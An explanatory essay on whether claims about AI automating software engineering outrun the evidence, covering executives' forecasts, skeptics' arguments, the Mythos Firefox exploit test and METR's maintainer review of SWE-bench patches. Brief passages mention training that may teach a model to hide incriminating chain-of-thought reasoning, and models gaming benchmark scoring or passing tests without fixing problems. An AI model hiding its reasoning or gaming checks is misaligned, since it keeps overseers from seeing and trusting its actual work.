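# Is AI hype outpacing the evidence? How to judge analyses of software-engineering automation

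## What is claimed about AI and software engineering

Software engineering is the work of deciding what a computer program should do, writing it, checking it and keeping it running. Since 2022, developers have handed a growing part of that work to large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and code and produce both on request. The early tools completed the line a developer was typing, while current ones can write, run and correct code for hours. Some people say that AI is close to automating software engineering, and others say that such claims go well beyond the evidence.

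Boris Cherny created Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, and heads the team that builds it. In an interview for Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, he said that he had not written a line of code in over six months, that coding is effectively "solved" for the kind of work he does, and that the title "software engineer" could start to disappear by the end of 2026. The chief executive of SAP, the German business software company, went further. He expects that human software development may soon stop entirely inside his company, according to Human Resources Director's *All our human developers could be replaced by AI within a few years* (2026).

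Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), take the opposite view in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. They reject the idea that mass layoffs will follow once AI passes some threshold of ability. They divide an engineer's work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering a result that someone is accountable for. AI has reduced the work of building, they argue, but better models alone will not reduce the other two parts.

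Cherny and his critics disagree less about jobs than the headlines suggest. Cherny told Platformer that coding is not solved yet for large, complicated codebases, and that if "engineer" means anyone who writes code or directs agents to write it, there will be 100 times more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor also think the number of software engineers will probably rise. They disagree with Cherny about who will do the work. Cherny sees designers, product managers and managers on his own team shipping code, and expects the roles to merge. Narayanan and Kapoor think that unlikely, because people have promised since the days of FORTRAN and COBOL that anyone would soon be able to program, and in their view the barrier was always judgement rather than syntax. The SAP forecast conflicts with both views.

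Reports of Cherny's forecast also differ on whether software engineers would lose their title, lose their jobs or work differently. Platformer reported that the job title could start to disappear. In November, Infobae's *El creador de Claude Code prevé que los empleos de ingeniero* (2026), citing CNN, reported his prediction that the jobs themselves would begin to disappear before the end of the year. iDNES.cz's *Muž, který naučil AI programovat. Boris Cherny z Anthropicu mění práci lidí*, which also draws on CNN, dates the forecast to March and reports it as a prediction that the profession would begin to change markedly. According to CNN, with a few weeks of 2026 left, the job still existed and its tasks had changed.

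### From requirement to release

Suppose customers of an online billing service ask for a button that downloads a whole year's invoices at once. The work starts with a requirement, a statement of what the software should do, which someone on the team writes up as an "issue" in a shared list of tasks. *"Coding is solved" misses the point* (Mastykarz, 2026) lists the questions that come up in a mature organisation before anyone writes code: which service owns the function, whether an existing interface already supplies the data, what the security rules are, which other systems the change will affect, and why nobody built it before. The answer to the last question might be that one large customer has 200,000 invoices and the download would crash the server.

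A developer then makes a branch, a separate copy of the project's code where she can work without disturbing anyone else, and writes the button there. From time to time she groups related changes, describes them in a line or two and saves them as a commit, which the team can later undo. When the button works on her machine, she opens a pull request, a proposal to add her commits to the project. A colleague reviews it and might send it back if, for example, the code never checks whether the person clicking the button owns the invoices. Once he is satisfied, someone merges the branch into the main version of the code. Customers get the button only when the firm issues a release, a version of the software with a number and a list of what has changed.

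Ewerlöf (2026), a working engineer, argues in *Coding is NOT solved* that maintenance, reliability and security make up most of the cost of software run at scale. MIT's *Can AI really code?* (2025) similarly describes engineers tidying up old designs, moving millions of lines from one programming language to another, hunting for faults and documenting decade-old code. Writing new code is therefore only part of the job, and its exact share is uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 review in which studies put coding at between 9% and 61% of developers' time. Cherny says coding took about half of his time before Claude Code.

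### Three generations of tools

The tools differ mainly in how many of these steps they cover. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) sorts them into three generations.

Autocomplete came first, with the launch of GitHub Copilot in June 2022. (GitHub is the website where many of the world's software projects keep their code.) Copilot proposes the next few lines as the developer types, and she accepts or ignores them. In the invoice button example, she still decides which files to change and puts every piece in place. Chatbots followed within months, and developers copied code from them by hand.

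From early 2025, developers could work with coding agents, which are AI systems that read, write, run and correct code over many steps to reach a goal a person has set. For example, a developer types "add a button that downloads all invoices for a year", and the agent finds the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if a test fails. The developer watches, interrupts and approves the agent's work. Demirer and colleagues call these synchronous agents because the person and the agent work at the same time.

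An asynchronous agent works on a task alone. With the one GitHub introduced in May 2025, the developer assigns the agent an issue as she would a colleague. The agent starts up on a remote computer, writes the code, commits it and opens a draft pull request. The developer first sees the result when she reviews it. Demirer and colleagues point out that the boundary with the previous generation of tools is blurry, because tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work either way, depending on how large a task the developer sets and how closely she watches.

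In their scheme, none of the three extends to the release, and a person still has to review what an agent proposes unless its output is good enough to accept unread, which puts the strain on review. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic's Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code*, reports that on some days Cherny manages tens of thousands of agents at once. Eight months earlier, in Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025), Cherny had said that an engineer should review every line of code. It is hard to see how one person could do that for so many agents if even a fraction of them are writing code.

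Ewerlöf accepts unread code in personal tools, in prototypes and in throwaway scripts whose results are easy to check, but not in healthcare, finance or aviation, where a mistake can lose money or kill people and somebody has to be accountable for it.

### Five claims that people run together

When people say that AI is automating software engineering, they may mean any of the following:

1. AI can do a given programming task.
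2. Developers use AI for it.
3. AI makes those developers faster.
4. Firms produce more software.
5. Firms need fewer engineers.

A test of the AI system provides evidence about its ability. Claims about use require a survey or a usage log, claims about speed require a comparison of work with and without the tool, claims about output require a count of releases, and claims about jobs require employment records. Evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for the next, as the invoice button example shows.

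Even if an agent can write the button correctly, developers may not give it the job, because they distrust its output or because their firm doesn't allow its code to be sent outside the company. Such reluctance seems to be common. In a Stack Overflow survey of 30,000 developers, mentioned by both Infobae and iDNES.cz, six in ten said they try to avoid AI. A Google survey that Michigan Public described a year earlier found that nearly all developers used it. Many developers may be using tools they would rather do without, but differences in the surveys' wording and samples may explain the gap just as well.

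A developer who does use the agent can still lose time. It may deliver the code in five minutes, and she may then spend the afternoon finding out why it calls a function that does not exist. An Amazon engineer told Michigan Public about a senior colleague who tried to rush a complicated project through with AI tools and ended up with code that did not work and that nobody understood. The engineer was redoing it by hand. This is one anecdote about the tools of 2025, so it shows only that using AI does not always save time, not how often it fails to.

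Suppose instead that the agent does save time, and the developer finishes by ten in the morning rather than by four in the afternoon. The only colleague who may approve changes to the billing code reads pull requests on Thursdays, and the firm issues one release a month, so customers get the button on the same day as they would have without AI. Something like this seems to happen on a large scale. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and estimate that all three generations of tools together raised commits by 180% and releases by 30%.

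Finally, even if the firm does ship more, whether it needs fewer engineers depends on how much more software people want. Suppose ten engineers ship 100 features a year, and AI halves the labour in each feature. If the firm still wants 100 features, it needs only five engineers. If cheaper features raise demand to 200, it needs all ten, and if demand reaches 300, it has to hire five more. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that each gain in software productivity has so far brought lower prices, new products and more developers. Narayanan and Kapoor note that farming instead came to need fewer workers, because there is a limit to how much people can eat.

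Demand for software engineers may not keep up this time as it did in the past, and there are already some signs of a slowdown. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study by Federal Reserve economists that found the number of software engineers in the United States is still growing, but by about 3 percentage points a year less than it would have without AI. Slower growth is bad for people looking for a first job, but it is far from the replacement of software engineers.

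Firms can also cut engineers before getting any benefit from AI. When Snap, the company behind Snapchat, laid off about 1,000 people in April 2026, its chief executive gave AI as the main reason and said it generated 65% of new code. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an activist investor had been demanding cost cuts, and that the jobs lost were not the ones most exposed to AI. They also cite a survey of over 1,000 executives, of whom 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI and 2% had made them because of AI already in use. A layoff announcement that names AI as the cause is therefore poor evidence of what AI can do.

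### Hype, level and trend

Hype is a claim that is stronger than the evidence offered for it at the time, so a hyped claim may still come true. For example, someone who announces that their lottery ticket will win has overclaimed, even if the ticket wins.

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months. That October, just after the deadline, Cherny said only that Claude Code wrote "most code" and declined to give a percentage. In his later Platformer interview, he said Claude Code had written all of its own code for over six months. The forecast therefore came true for that team, at most a few months late, but Cherny's remarks don't show whether it came true for the industry as a whole. Whether the forecast was hype depends on what evidence Amodei could have given in March 2025 for so steep a rise, not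 on whether it came true.

Skeptical claims about automation can also go beyond their evidence. Ewerlöf writes that coding is one of the last areas that the current generation of language models will take over. He bases this on his own experience and on the argument that computers don't tolerate faulty logic. But Narayanan and Kapoor, who are also skeptics, treat software engineering as the profession in which AI's capabilities are furthest along. Ewerlöf's point about accountability is much better supported than his claim that coding will be among the last areas to be taken over.

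Much of the disagreement comes from confusing level with trend. The level is what AI systems can do at a given date, and the trend is how fast that is changing. The title of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay contains a claim of each kind. The claim that AI "hasn't" replaced software engineers is about the level, and employment figures bear on it directly. The claim that it "won't" is about the future, so no figure from 2026 can settle it. They argue that people will keep making the higher-level decisions as AI takes over the simpler ones, and that law and custom can keep people accountable however capable the models become. They may well be right, but the "won't" needs this separate argument because it doesn't follow from the "hasn't". Enthusiasts tend to make the reverse mistake, treating the level that a steep trend points to as if AI had already reached it.

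Ability and use can also change at very different speeds. Cherny compares AI to the tractor, which was invented in the 1890s but took decades to replace the horse on American farms. He expects AI to go through the same stages much faster, but adds that anyone who claims to know is guessing.

Two measures of the trend in AI ability alone come up often. The evaluation group METR publishes the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many standard tests into a single score, on a scale that puts OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

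## The argument that AI hype outruns the evidence

AI companies usually accompany a new model with a system card, the company's own report on what the model can do and what risks it poses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model available only to selected partners, came out on 7 April and described "a striking leap" in benchmark scores. Twelve days later, James Fodor's *Against Credulous AI Hype* (2026) objected to how trustingly people had received the card. Fodor belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and he posted the piece on the movement's forum, where many readers take the prospect of human-level AI very seriously. He has written there since 2023 about what he sees as the intrinsic limits of language models.

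The complaint is older than Mythos. Johnson and Menzies (2024), in *AI Over-Hype*, told software professionals that they had an ethical duty to rally against exaggerated claims, and that simple empirical methods would be enough to monitor real progress. Put together, the skeptics' argument runs like this:

1. Most news about what AI can do comes from companies that gain money if people believe it.
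2. Nobody has shown that the benchmarks measure the abilities they are supposed to measure.
3. People who follow AI pass over the results that count against it.
4. Earlier promises about AI did not come true on time.
5. Current claims therefore deserve less belief than they get.

Fodor argues for the first three premises, and the fourth comes up whenever people discuss AI executives' forecasts. He accepts that language models have improved significantly in recent years but disputes what people infer from that improvement.

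### The Firefox test

Fodor's best example is a security test. A browser bug becomes dangerous when someone writes an exploit, code that uses the bug to do something the browser should prevent. Rob Wiblin, a podcaster well known in effective altruism, told his audience that Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, could turn a Firefox bug into something really harmful only 1% of the time, while Mythos could do it 72% of the time.

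According to *Firefox 147*, a summary of that part of the system card, Anthropic gave each model the component of Firefox that runs JavaScript, inside a program that imitated part of the browser. It left out the process sandbox, which keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer, and other defences. The model had to write an exploit that read a secret and copied it to another directory, which JavaScript alone cannot do. Each model had five attempts at each of 50 categories of crash, or 250 in all. Mythos succeeded fully in 72.4% of its attempts (181) and Opus 4.6 in 0.8% (two). Including partial successes, the figures were 84% and 15.2%.

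Fodor adds two facts that Wiblin left out. Nearly all of Mythos's successes used the same two bugs, which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had since fixed. When Anthropic removed those two bugs and ran the test again, Mythos fully succeeded 4.4% of the time.

Two crash categories out of 50 would account for only ten of the 250 attempts, but Mythos succeeded in 181. It must have reached the same two bugs from many different starting points, or else many of the crashes had the same cause. Either way, the 72% success rate mostly reflects how reliably Mythos could exploit two weak points in an old version of Firefox. That is a serious problem for anyone using that version, but a poor guide to how Mythos would do against other vulnerabilities.

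Wiblin's sentence was hype in the sense used here, because it claimed more than the test could support. Anthropic, however, had run the second test itself and reported the result, so the exaggeration arose between the system card and the podcast.

Fodor, too, leaves out that Mythos was still better at writing exploits than its predecessor, Opus 4.6. If the number of attempts stayed the same, Mythos's 4.4% success rate is 11 successes, while Opus 4.6 managed two even with both of the easy bugs available. That is a small sample for judging how much better Mythos was. But the test gives no reason to think that Mythos could break into an up-to-date Firefox 72% of the time with the browser's defences switched on. The day after the announcement, the psychologist Gary Marcus made much the same point in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement … was overblown*, calling the result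 more a proof of concept than an immediate threat because Anthropic had turned the sandboxing off.

In September 2026, Anthropic was still reporting results on Firefox 147 for its newer models. Readers of those scores need to know whether the test still included the two bugs.

### Finding bugs and exploiting them

Fodor also mentions an "independent analysis" that found many of the same vulnerabilities with much smaller, open models. This drew the sharpest reply in the comments, from forum member calebp, who accused him of applying "more rigour to the bullish case than the bearish one". The analysis came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding security bugs, and whose business depends on the surrounding software mattering more than the model. According to calebp, AISLE had shown the small models selected pieces of code that contained the bugs, which is much easier than finding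 them in a whole codebase. It had also not reported how often the models raised false alarms, so a model that called every piece of code vulnerable would pass the test.

These are good objections to that analysis, and Fodor should have mentioned AISLE's interest in the result. But better evidence for his side appeared later in the same thread. Both AISLE's system and Mythos had scanned curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. One commenter reported that AISLE had found five vulnerabilities serious enough to be listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known security flaws, and that Mythos had found one. Mythos went second, when the easier bugs may already have been gone. AISLE's founder then commented that his company had scanned curl again after Mythos and found six more. He has an obvious interest in the comparison. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has no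 such obvious interest, and he wrote that he saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced issues than earlier AI tools had.

The argument is easier to settle if finding bugs is separated from exploiting them. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that had early access to Mythos, ran other leading models through the same software. It reported that they found a fair number of the same bugs but stopped before combining them into a working attack. Mythos could chain several minor bugs into a severe one. AISLE's results are therefore relevant to claims that Mythos was uniquely good at finding bugs, but they have little bearing on the Firefox test, which was about exploits. Fodor used them as if they undercut the 72% figure.

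The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by Mythos, compared with 22 found by Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that Mozilla's official advisory credits Claude with only three CVE entries. Both counts can be right, since a software maker can put many internally found bugs under one entry, but outsiders will find it hard to judge how serious the 271 were. It is also unclear how much of the rise from 22 came from the model and how much from a bigger search, and Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits "other AI models" as well. Still, the bugs were probably real, since Mozilla's developers had no reason to spend weeks fixing false reports.

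### Companies with something to sell

Fodor treats every model release as advertising, because each one costs billions of dollars and may attract billions more in investment. He concludes that readers should start from doubt, not that everything in a system card is false. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, is harsher and would "almost entirely discount" what AI companies claim until someone can check it independently.

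calebp finds this hard to square with how AI companies behave. Telling business customers that your product might be extremely dangerous is an odd way to sell it. So is admitting to mistakes that outsiders would have struggled to discover. His example is a company's admission that it had accidentally trained a model against its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such training may teach a model to keep incriminating reasoning out of sight, which makes the admission embarrassing for a company that sells itself on safety.

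His two examples are not equally strong. A company that warns its model is dangerously powerful is also claiming that the model is powerful, and another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had called GPT-2 too dangerous to release years earlier. Fodor suspects that Anthropic announced Mythos without releasing it in order to build excitement before selling shares to the public. The admission of a botched training run is the stronger example, because it gives customers no reason to buy a model. The 4.4% figure is a similar admission, since Anthropic could have published only the 72%.

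Fodor and Wiblin also disagree about what Anthropic's revenue shows. The company's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in about three months. Wiblin took this as a fair proxy for how useful its models had become, and wrote that Mythos would probably push the figure into the hundreds of billions. Fodor called the estimate "pure marketing for potential investors" and said that AI companies heavily subsidise usage, so revenue is a poor measure of economic value. A commenter defended Wiblin, saying he was only extending a trend, since another tripling would bring revenue to about $100 billion. But reaching "hundreds of billions" would take most of a further tripling, and the only reason Wiblin gave for expecting growth to keep up its pace was that it had done so far.

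People with no product to sell can still want a claim to be true because it would prove them right. A researcher at MIT FutureTech who comments as alexfogelson thinks effective altruists are especially prone to confirmation bias about AI, because they predicted much of what has happened and tend to expect the rest of their scenario to follow. In his experience, most of them think Claude Code has already turned software engineering into something close to a loop that runs without people.

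A product can be useful even if its seller has an interest in promoting it. Willison (2026), in *Don't fall into the anti-AI hype*, recommends a piece by fellow programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who argues that programming has changed regardless of whether AI companies get their money back or some chief executive says something absurd. Developers can try the tools themselves. Their experience is evidence from outside the companies, although these developers chose to use AI and may not have measured its effects.

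### What the benchmarks measure

Fodor's main objection to AI benchmarks is that few of their makers have done what psychologists call validation, which means checking that a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Most choose tasks that they hope are related to that ability. If a driving school used a written quiz to identify good drivers, for example, validating the quiz would mean checking whether pupils with high marks had fewer accidents.

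Fodor also objects that the answers to a published benchmark soon end up in the text that companies use to train new models, which can then repeat them from memory. Researchers call this contamination. He adds that even when the answers stay secret, a model may have trained on problems so similar to the test that its score overstates how well it would do on less familiar ones. He cites one study in which models beat humans on a standard set of questions about X-rays without seeing any of the images, and another that reached 100% on several major benchmarks without solving a single task, usually by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Some of the best-known coding benchmarks have similar problems.

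According to Fodor, the Mythos system card has only a few pages on contamination. Anthropic argued there that memorisation could not explain most of the improvement on the benchmarks it checked. Fodor replies that performance fell significantly when Anthropic kept only the 20% of questions the model was least likely to have memorised.

The drop could mean that memorisation had inflated the original scores. But a question may also look unlikely to have been memorised because its answer is long and unusual, and such questions are probably harder in general. Telling these explanations apart would require testing an older model on the same 20% of questions. If Mythos beat the older model by as much on those questions as on the rest, memorisation would not explain the improvement, even if it had raised both models' scores. A claim of progress depends on Mythos's lead over older models, and Fodor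 reports that its score fell but not whether that lead shrank.

calebp replied that the criticism was sound in principle but aimed at few actual people, since hardly anyone in effective altruism changes their mind because of a raw benchmark score. He added that METR had openly said that its own tests were becoming too easy. Companies sometimes say so as well. *Section 3*, a summary of the system card's pages on computer security, records that both Opus 4.6 and Mythos got perfect scores on a benchmark called Cybench, and that Anthropic no longer considered it informative. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model has to reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software, the score rose from 0.51 for Opus 4.5 to 0.67 for Opus 4.6 and 0.83 for Mythos. Those vulnerabilities are real, which answers part of the complaint about validity, but they are also already known, so contamination remains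 possible.

Even a benchmark with none of these faults might not show whether a product is useful. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on his work with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan describes a "big gap" between models and products. In the earlier invoice button example, the firm needs to know whether the tool works with its own code and security rules, which no public benchmark covers.

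### Results that go against the trend

The third premise is about readers more than companies. Fodor says he rarely sees effective altruists discuss the many studies in which language models learned superficial shortcuts instead of the structure of a task and then failed when researchers changed the task slightly. He also points to evidence that a model's written reasoning often does not match the computation that produced its answer. He thinks these problems may reflect fundamental limits of the methods behind today's leading models.

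Fodor gives the recent example of Claude Opus 4.7, which did markedly worse than its predecessor on the MRCR benchmark. MRCR tests whether a model can pick the right item out of a long text that contains many similar ones. Anthropic replied that it had kept MRCR in the system card "for scientific honesty" but was phasing it out because people do not use long texts in this way. Fodor thinks the reply shows that Anthropic cares more about typical use than about robust, general ability.

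In software, at least, Anthropic's answer is not entirely convincing. Large codebases are full of near-duplicates. A billing service might contain six functions for fetching invoices, of which four are obsolete, one fails to check who owns the invoices, and one is right. An agent that picks the wrong function makes much the same kind of mistake that MRCR tests for. This example doesn't show whether Opus 4.7 makes that mistake more often than the previous model. A test on real codebases would settle that question better than either side's intuition.

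calebp's reply is that he does not know what Fodor wants companies to do instead. "Genuine intelligence" has no agreed definition and no agreed test, whereas coding ability and economic value can at least be measured. He adds that prominent researchers have confidently announced fundamental limits of language models ever since such models appeared, without much success. He grants that this does not make the current arguments wrong.

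The MRCR result also doesn't fit well into an argument about hype, because Anthropic published it. If readers overlooked it, the fault is theirs, as Fodor accepts in the premise. Skeptics are being just as selective if they remember the fall on MRCR but forget the rise on CyberGym.

### Scoring the predictions

The forecast skeptics bring up most often is one Dario Amodei made in March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said of a world in which AI writes 90% of the code: "I think we'll be there in three to six months". In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure.

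The second half of the forecast almost immediately appeared without its "may". Fortune (2025) quoted the word in its article, but the caption under Amodei's photograph had him saying that AI would be writing all code by the same time next year. Judging his forecast by the caption would hold him to a claim he did not make.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* checked the first half a little over seven months later. Redwood, an AI safety research group, charitably assumed that Amodei meant only code at Anthropic, and it counted code that staff had merged into shared projects. From public statements and private conversations with employees, it estimated that AI wrote about half of this code, though a minority of teams had reached 90%. With single-use scripts included, the company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

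Amodei described the result more favourably. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. He later told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams, "not uniformly". Journalists reported the first answer. Redwood blames Amodei more than the journalists, and objects more to his failure to admit that the prediction was wrong than to the error itself.

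Redwood reads Amodei's "three to six months" as giving about a 65% chance that AI would write 90% of the code within six months. In the autumn of 2025, it expected this to take nine to fifteen months instead. On that reading, Amodei was right about the direction but underestimated the time by a factor of two or three. He left a 35% chance of a later date, and someone who had left 80% would have given a little over twice as much probability to what happened. That is worse than a good forecaster would like, but far from disgraceful. The miss looks considerably worse if he meant all professional programming, which is how many listeners would have understood "the code".

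Even if the forecast had come true on time, it would have meant less than it seems to. Redwood guesses that engineers at a company where AI writes 90% of the code are less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code. A reader of Redwood's piece thought the gain would be at least fourfold, arguing that good firms do not merge bad code, but neither the reader nor Redwood had measured it.

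In a later interview, published as *We are near the end of the exponential*, Amodei judges his record over a longer period. He says that the technology has advanced roughly as he expected, give or take a year or two, although he might not have predicted the specific direction of code. That margin is reasonable for a forecast about a decade, but almost any error in a forecast about the next six months would fall within it.

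Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, similarly predicted in January 2025 that Meta and other companies would probably have an AI that year that could do the work of a mid-level engineer. In July 2026 he said that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. His prediction is hard to score exactly, because "mid-level engineer" could mean someone who completes assigned tasks or someone who can look after a whole service. But Zuckerberg himself counts it as a disappointment, even though Meta's heavy spending on AI gave him a strong incentive not to.

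Other forecasts have been too low, which weakens the case for the fourth premise. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and experienced forecasters, asked experts how well AI would do in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. The median forecast was 14%. GPT-5.2 scored 33%, though on an earlier set of problems, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable. Anyone who accepts the second premise will add that solving puzzles with known right answers is very different from maintaining a billing system. But the experts were forecasting results on this benchmark, whatever its faults, and GPT-5.2 scored more than double their median forecast.

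Skeptics have also made failed predictions. After GPT-5's release in August 2025, Fodor commented that OpenAI had failed to build anything much more capable than GPT-4 despite two years of effort and enormous spending, and that the world was seeing "massive" diminishing returns. The CyberGym scores and the Firefox test come from another company, so they cannot refute a claim about OpenAI, but they make it hard to believe that the field as a whole had stalled.

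Software maintainers have also had to revise their opinions. In July 2025, Stenberg published a piece condemning the worthless AI-written bug reports sent to curl, but in October he praised a new generation of AI tools that had found real bugs. Mozilla likewise recalls that a few months before its work with Mythos, AI-written bug reports were mostly known as unwanted "slop". Stenberg and Mozilla were probably both right earlier about the tools they had seen at the time.

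Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, reads the record the opposite way. He thinks effective altruists who once dismissed radical AI forecasts took too narrow a view of evidence, and that progress has repeatedly outrun conventional predictions. Both his case and the skeptics' rest on predictions that people chose after they knew the results. A fair test would start from a list of forecasts with dates and clear definitions, drawn up before anyone knew the results, including the dull ones that nobody remembers.

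These examples are few, but they are more compatible than either side suggests, because AI can advance faster than specialists expect and still more slowly than the people selling it say. Two chief executives expected AI to do programmers' work sooner than it did, and the median expert expected lower scores than AI achieved.

### How much less belief

The first four premises are each partly true, but the conclusion also depends on how much people believe the claims now, which none of the premises addresses and which varies by audience. A listener who took from Wiblin's podcast that Mythos could break into Firefox 72% of the time should believe less, while a developer who last tried an AI tool in 2024 and has ignored every announcement since should probably believe more. calebp complains that Fodor never says what evidence would persuade him that the excitement is reasonable. Without that,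 readers told to "be more skeptical" can't tell when they are skeptical enough.

Discounting all claims equally, as Newport recommends, would throw away good information. Redwood trusts specific and precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, because they have more safeguards against falsehoods, and puts little trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks. The two main cases fit this distinction. The card gave the number of attempts, the missing defences and the result without the two bugs, so Fodor could use Anthropic's own numbers to challenge the headline figure. The "absolutely true" remark came with no definition of code, and an outside group had to use private sources to find out what it meant.

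Distrust of a source is also not evidence that its claim is false. If a company would announce a breakthrough whether or not it had one, the announcement gives readers no reason to believe the claim more or less than they did before.

The most developed skeptical position, set out in Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compares AI to electricity and the internet and does not rely on the charge of hype. They call "normal technology" a description of present AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat it. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, stresses that they never claimed AI was boring or unimportant. In Narayanan's slides, a new method must become a product, then people must adopt it and finally change how they live and work around it. Each stage takes time, however good the method is.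 Language models are the method, AI code editors are the product, and individuals who build simple apps with AI are an example of early adoption.

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept every figure in the Mythos system card, and the most favourable interpretation of each, and still expect software firms to change gradually, as they do in their 2026 essay on software engineers. Their argument depends little on the size of the Firefox figure, so showing that the figure was inflated does not help it. To refute them, someone would have to show that firms are reorganising around AI much faster than they did around earlier technologies.

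This makes the position sturdier than Fodor's but slower to test, because it allows for steep rises in what models can do. The companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, seems to acknowledge that the position attracts people for the wrong reasons. It describes a surge of interest after GPT-5 disappointed many users, and finds the surge strange. If one product update can change someone's view of where AI is going, the essay questions how reliable the evidence behind that view was. The same question applies to anyone whose view changed in April 2026 because of one figure about Firefox.

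## What coding benchmarks and demonstrations show

SWE-bench Verified, published in August 2024, became the coding benchmark that AI companies quoted when they announced new models. It consists of 500 programming tasks taken from real projects. Fodor complains that few benchmark makers check whether their tests measure the right ability, but two organisations checked this one in 2026. METR had the people who maintain the software judge the models' work, and OpenAI had engineers inspect the tasks.

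### How SWE-bench Verified works

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the benchmark's tasks are built. Each task starts from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects and the pull request that resolved it. The model gets the text of the issue and the repository (the project's full collection of code) as it stood before the fix, and must produce a patch, a set of changes to that code.

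A program applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other set passes on the old code and should still pass after the patch, which catches patches that break something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

One task comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Someone had reported that Django accepted usernames with a line break at the end. The human fix changed one symbol in each of two lines. For a task like this, a hidden test would check that Django rejects a name ending in a line break, and older tests would confirm that ordinary names still work.

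The original SWE-bench came out in 2023 and contained many tasks that were unfair or impossible. For the Verified version, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. A score of 60% means a model's patches passed the tests on 300 of the 500.

Unlike the work in the earlier invoice button example, a SWE-bench task begins after someone has decided what the software should do and written it up, and ends before a colleague reviews the code. The task is also usually small. In METR's sample, the human-written fixes changed about 17 lines on average.

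### What the maintainers would accept

In March 2026, Parker Whitfill and three colleagues at METR published a study that added the missing review. They recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests written by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. For each one, they said whether they would merge it and, if not, why.

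METR did not tell the maintainers which pull requests came from an AI. It asked them to review as they normally would, except that they had to work without the automatic checks that usually run on a new pull request and were to ignore that the models had not written their own tests. Ignoring the missing tests favoured the models, since a maintainer might otherwise reject a patch for that alone.

Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 32 of them (68%). They rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to something they would merge, so many of the refusals were probably about small matters on which maintainers disagree.

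METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, the rate at which the same maintainers accepted the human patches. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's attempts, its adjusted score is 50%, meaning they accepted its work half as often as the human patches. The automated score needs no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests.

After this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points lower when based on maintainers' decisions than when based on the tests. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. LeadDev gave a higher figure, between half and two-thirds depending on the model, which matches METR's results before the adjustment.

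The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. By a standard calculation, the true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, and a model with 34% of its attempts accepted would then score between 42% and 62%. The exact size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but there is still a gap across this range.

Maintainers rejected patches for poor code quality, for breaking other code and for failing to fix the problem. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* stresses that many of the patches had functional errors. Some readers may regard the objections to quality as fussy, since they cover code that is long-winded or ignores the project's conventions. A patch with functional errors can pass because a test checks only the cases its writer thought of. If the only test for the invoice button has a customer download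 her own invoices, a version that lets her download everyone else's will pass.

The reasons patches failed varied from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. With Claude 4 Opus, the share of patches that maintainers accepted hardly rose, but many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

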